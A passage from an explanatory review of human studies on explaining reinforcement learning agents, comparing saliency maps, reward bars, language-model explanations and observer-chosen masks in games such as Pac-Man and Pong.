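Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars, which divide the agent's prediction of future reward into types. If Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after action a in state s, the bars show the parts of the sum

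Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

One part might be the expected points for damaging an enemy fort, and another the expected penalty for damaging a friendly one. The maps showed how much each part changed when the program altered an object, for instance by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy.

The 124 participants had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decisions, predicted which of four targets it would attack. They then saw what it did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

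People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Descriptions also differed significantly between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

More information helped people describe the agent's general approach, but it could make a particular action harder to predict. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's action least accurately and the group with neither predicted it most accurately. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

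The reward bars did reveal a flaw that was hard to see from the agent's play. The agent expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight participants pointed this out. All eight had seen the bars, but so had about half of all participants, so most people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw.

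Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, varied which moments of play people saw and whether they saw saliency maps. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards, then showed 133 online participants short videos of each. Some videos showed situations likely to come up in play. Others showed varied situations in which the agent's value estimates differed greatly between actions, so the choice of action mattered. Participants picked up to three objects they thought were most important to each agent's strategy. The table gives their average scores for this task, summed over the three agents.

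| Situations in the videos | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to come up | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Important to the agent's choice | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Showing people important situations raised their scores significantly, with or without maps, but adding maps did not. With ordinary situations, the average score was about half as high when people saw maps. The researchers appear to have tested only for an improvement, so their analysis doesn't show whether this drop was more than chance. When the videos showed important situations, the maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies (2.13 compared with 1.50, p = 0.088).

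These scores depend on an answer key that two of the researchers wrote before the study. For the agent rewarded only for eating power pills, choosing the pills or Pac-Man earned a point and choosing anything else lost one. The key therefore reflects what people who trained the agents thought mattered. A participant who correctly noticed that an agent relied on something unexpected would have lost a point.

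Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. In a shorter version of the paper, Huber and colleagues quote one who didn't know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. They suggest that maps are harder to use for agents than for image classifiers. When a classifier's map marks a dog's ears, the connection to the label "dog" is obvious, but when a map for Ms. Pac-Man marks a ghost, the viewer still has to work out whether the agent is chasing it, avoiding it or waiting for it to pass.

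An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), also found that participants could match object saliency maps to the corresponding Pac-Man scenes fairly well, but that plain screenshots were just as helpful for predicting the agent's behaviour. The paper suggests that too little training and the difficulties of testing people in groups may have held back those who saw the maps.

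Greydanus and colleagues had more success when they tested whether saliency maps help non-experts detect agents that earn high rewards for the wrong reasons. They report that the maps did help, using agents they had trained to rely on hint pixels. A map suits this task because the suspicious feature has its own place on the screen, and the viewer doesn't have to work out how the agent uses it. Because the researchers had created the dependence themselves, they also didn't have to guess what the correct answers were.

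### Preference and trust

Some studies measure which explanations people prefer. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), 32 participants compared explanations of ten actions by a simulated medic and engineer. They preferred a language model's explanations to sentences that a template produced directly from a representation of the agents' behaviour, but they did not prefer human-written explanations to the language model's. The template's sentences often included facts such as "not in room", which the paper describes as less helpful. But if such a fact is part of the rule that describes the agent, leaving it out makes the explanation less complete, even if people prefer it.

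*Understanding Your Agent* (2023) partly addresses this by testing accuracy separately from helpfulness. Its participants could also see what the agent did next before choosing the more helpful explanation, so they could reject one that contradicted what they saw. However, several reasons could fit the same behaviour.

Ratings have a similar limit, because people would have to test the agent to find out whether an explanation is precise. The survey in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) asks people to rate explanations for completeness, precision and trust, among other qualities, but its precision ratings only measure how precise the explanations seem to them.

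Claims about trust need evidence from people too. Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, say their method advances trust in multi-agent systems. It looks for the moments when replacing an agent's action with a random one would change the reward most. Their abstract reports gains in fidelity, learning efficiency and robustness, which are properties of the explanations and the agents rather than measures of people's trust. Even a measured rise in trust could be harmful if the agent is bad at its task. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf, a question with a right answer.

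### Comparing masks with human gaze

Shi and colleagues also say that SSINet's selective masks are consistent with how people direct their gaze. They say the masks favour nearby lane lines over distant ones, much as human eyes favour the most important information. They cite earlier research on gaze but don't compare their masks with eye recordings.

The resemblance between SSINet's masks and human gaze is weak evidence about what the policy uses. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so they have to choose where to look, but the driving network receives every pixel at once and doesn't have to ignore any. SSINet is also penalised for keeping pixels, so its masks could look selective even if the policy depended slightly on every part of the image.

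Eye recordings don't fully capture the information people use. A driver may notice a car at the edge of vision, remember a sign that has gone out of view, or stare at a billboard without reacting to it. High overlap between a mask and human gaze therefore means only that the mask marks places where people look.

An agent can also succeed by looking where people don't. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". They attribute this to the game being deterministic, which lets the agent win with a precise, practised series of moves. Most people would watch the ball, so a faithful map of this agent would match human gaze poorly, while a map copied from recordings of human eye movements would match perfectly but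 misrepresent what the agent relies on.

However, the map may understate the ball's importance. The method blurs only the latest image, and the agent has a memory, so it could still use the ball's position from earlier images. Changing the ball's path over several images would show whether it does.

Gaze recordings can still help engineers choose what to test. If a mask marks something people never look at, such as a score display, an engineer can change it and see whether the agent's action changes. Agreement with human gaze may make a mask easier to read, but it can also give people false confidence. The maps of Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents looked sensible and could have had this effect.

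Describing a saliency map as gaze adds to the confusion. Anderson and colleagues told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", but the maps showed how much the agent's predictions changed when an object changed. Someone who takes the comparison literally may assume that the agent recognises the object and notices nothing else.

### Masks chosen for an observer

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, choose a mask according to what an observer will infer from it. Their agent moves through a tunnel with obstacles and coloured cells. Each possible policy seeks cells of one colour, and the agent models an observer trying to work out which policy it is following.

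For a state s and a mask m, the modelled observer gives each policy π a probability proportional to exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities on the full state and on the masked state. D is zero if masking doesn't change the action probabilities. The agent then picks the mask that gives its actual policy the highest probability.

For one policy, making D small is a form of action matching, but comparing several policies can lead to a different mask. The table gives invented values of D for an agent that seeks red cells, where the observer considers only red-seeking and blue-seeking policies.

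| What the mask shows | D for the red-seeking policy | D for the blue-seeking policy | Observer's probability for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| A red cell | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.82 |

Showing the obstacle reproduces the agent's actions better than showing the red cell, so a mask chosen by action matching would show the obstacle. But both policies avoid obstacles, so seeing an obstacle doesn't help the observer tell the policies apart. The mask chosen for communication therefore shows the red cell.

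In Persiani and Hellström's first examples, the masks marked red cells and obstacles but left out cells of other colours, because those would have suggested other policies. These results are a few pictures without measurements. In the paper's user study, a program described a robot's plan in words instead of showing masks. Participants guessed the robot's goal sooner when the program picked the most informative steps than when it described the plan in forward or reverse order.

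Leaving the other colours out of the mask can hide the agent's dependence on them. Persiani and Hellström also adjust their agents to make their goals more obvious, by penalizing actions that would be likely under another policy. At the strongest setting, the average reward ratio for the other colours fell from 0.29 to 0.11, as the agent steered around those cells. Its actions then depend on where the cells are, but a mask that avoids suggesting the wrong goal leaves them out. This is a deliberate version of the encoding problem, in which the choice of features conveys information that the features don't contain.

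Such a mask may be the better explanation for a passenger who wants to know where a robot is going, but an engineer looking for a misleading cue needs to see the dependence that the mask leaves out. The observer can also recognise only the policies on its list. If a car steers by a row of buildings and every policy on the list follows lane lines, no mask can lead the observer to the car's actual policy.
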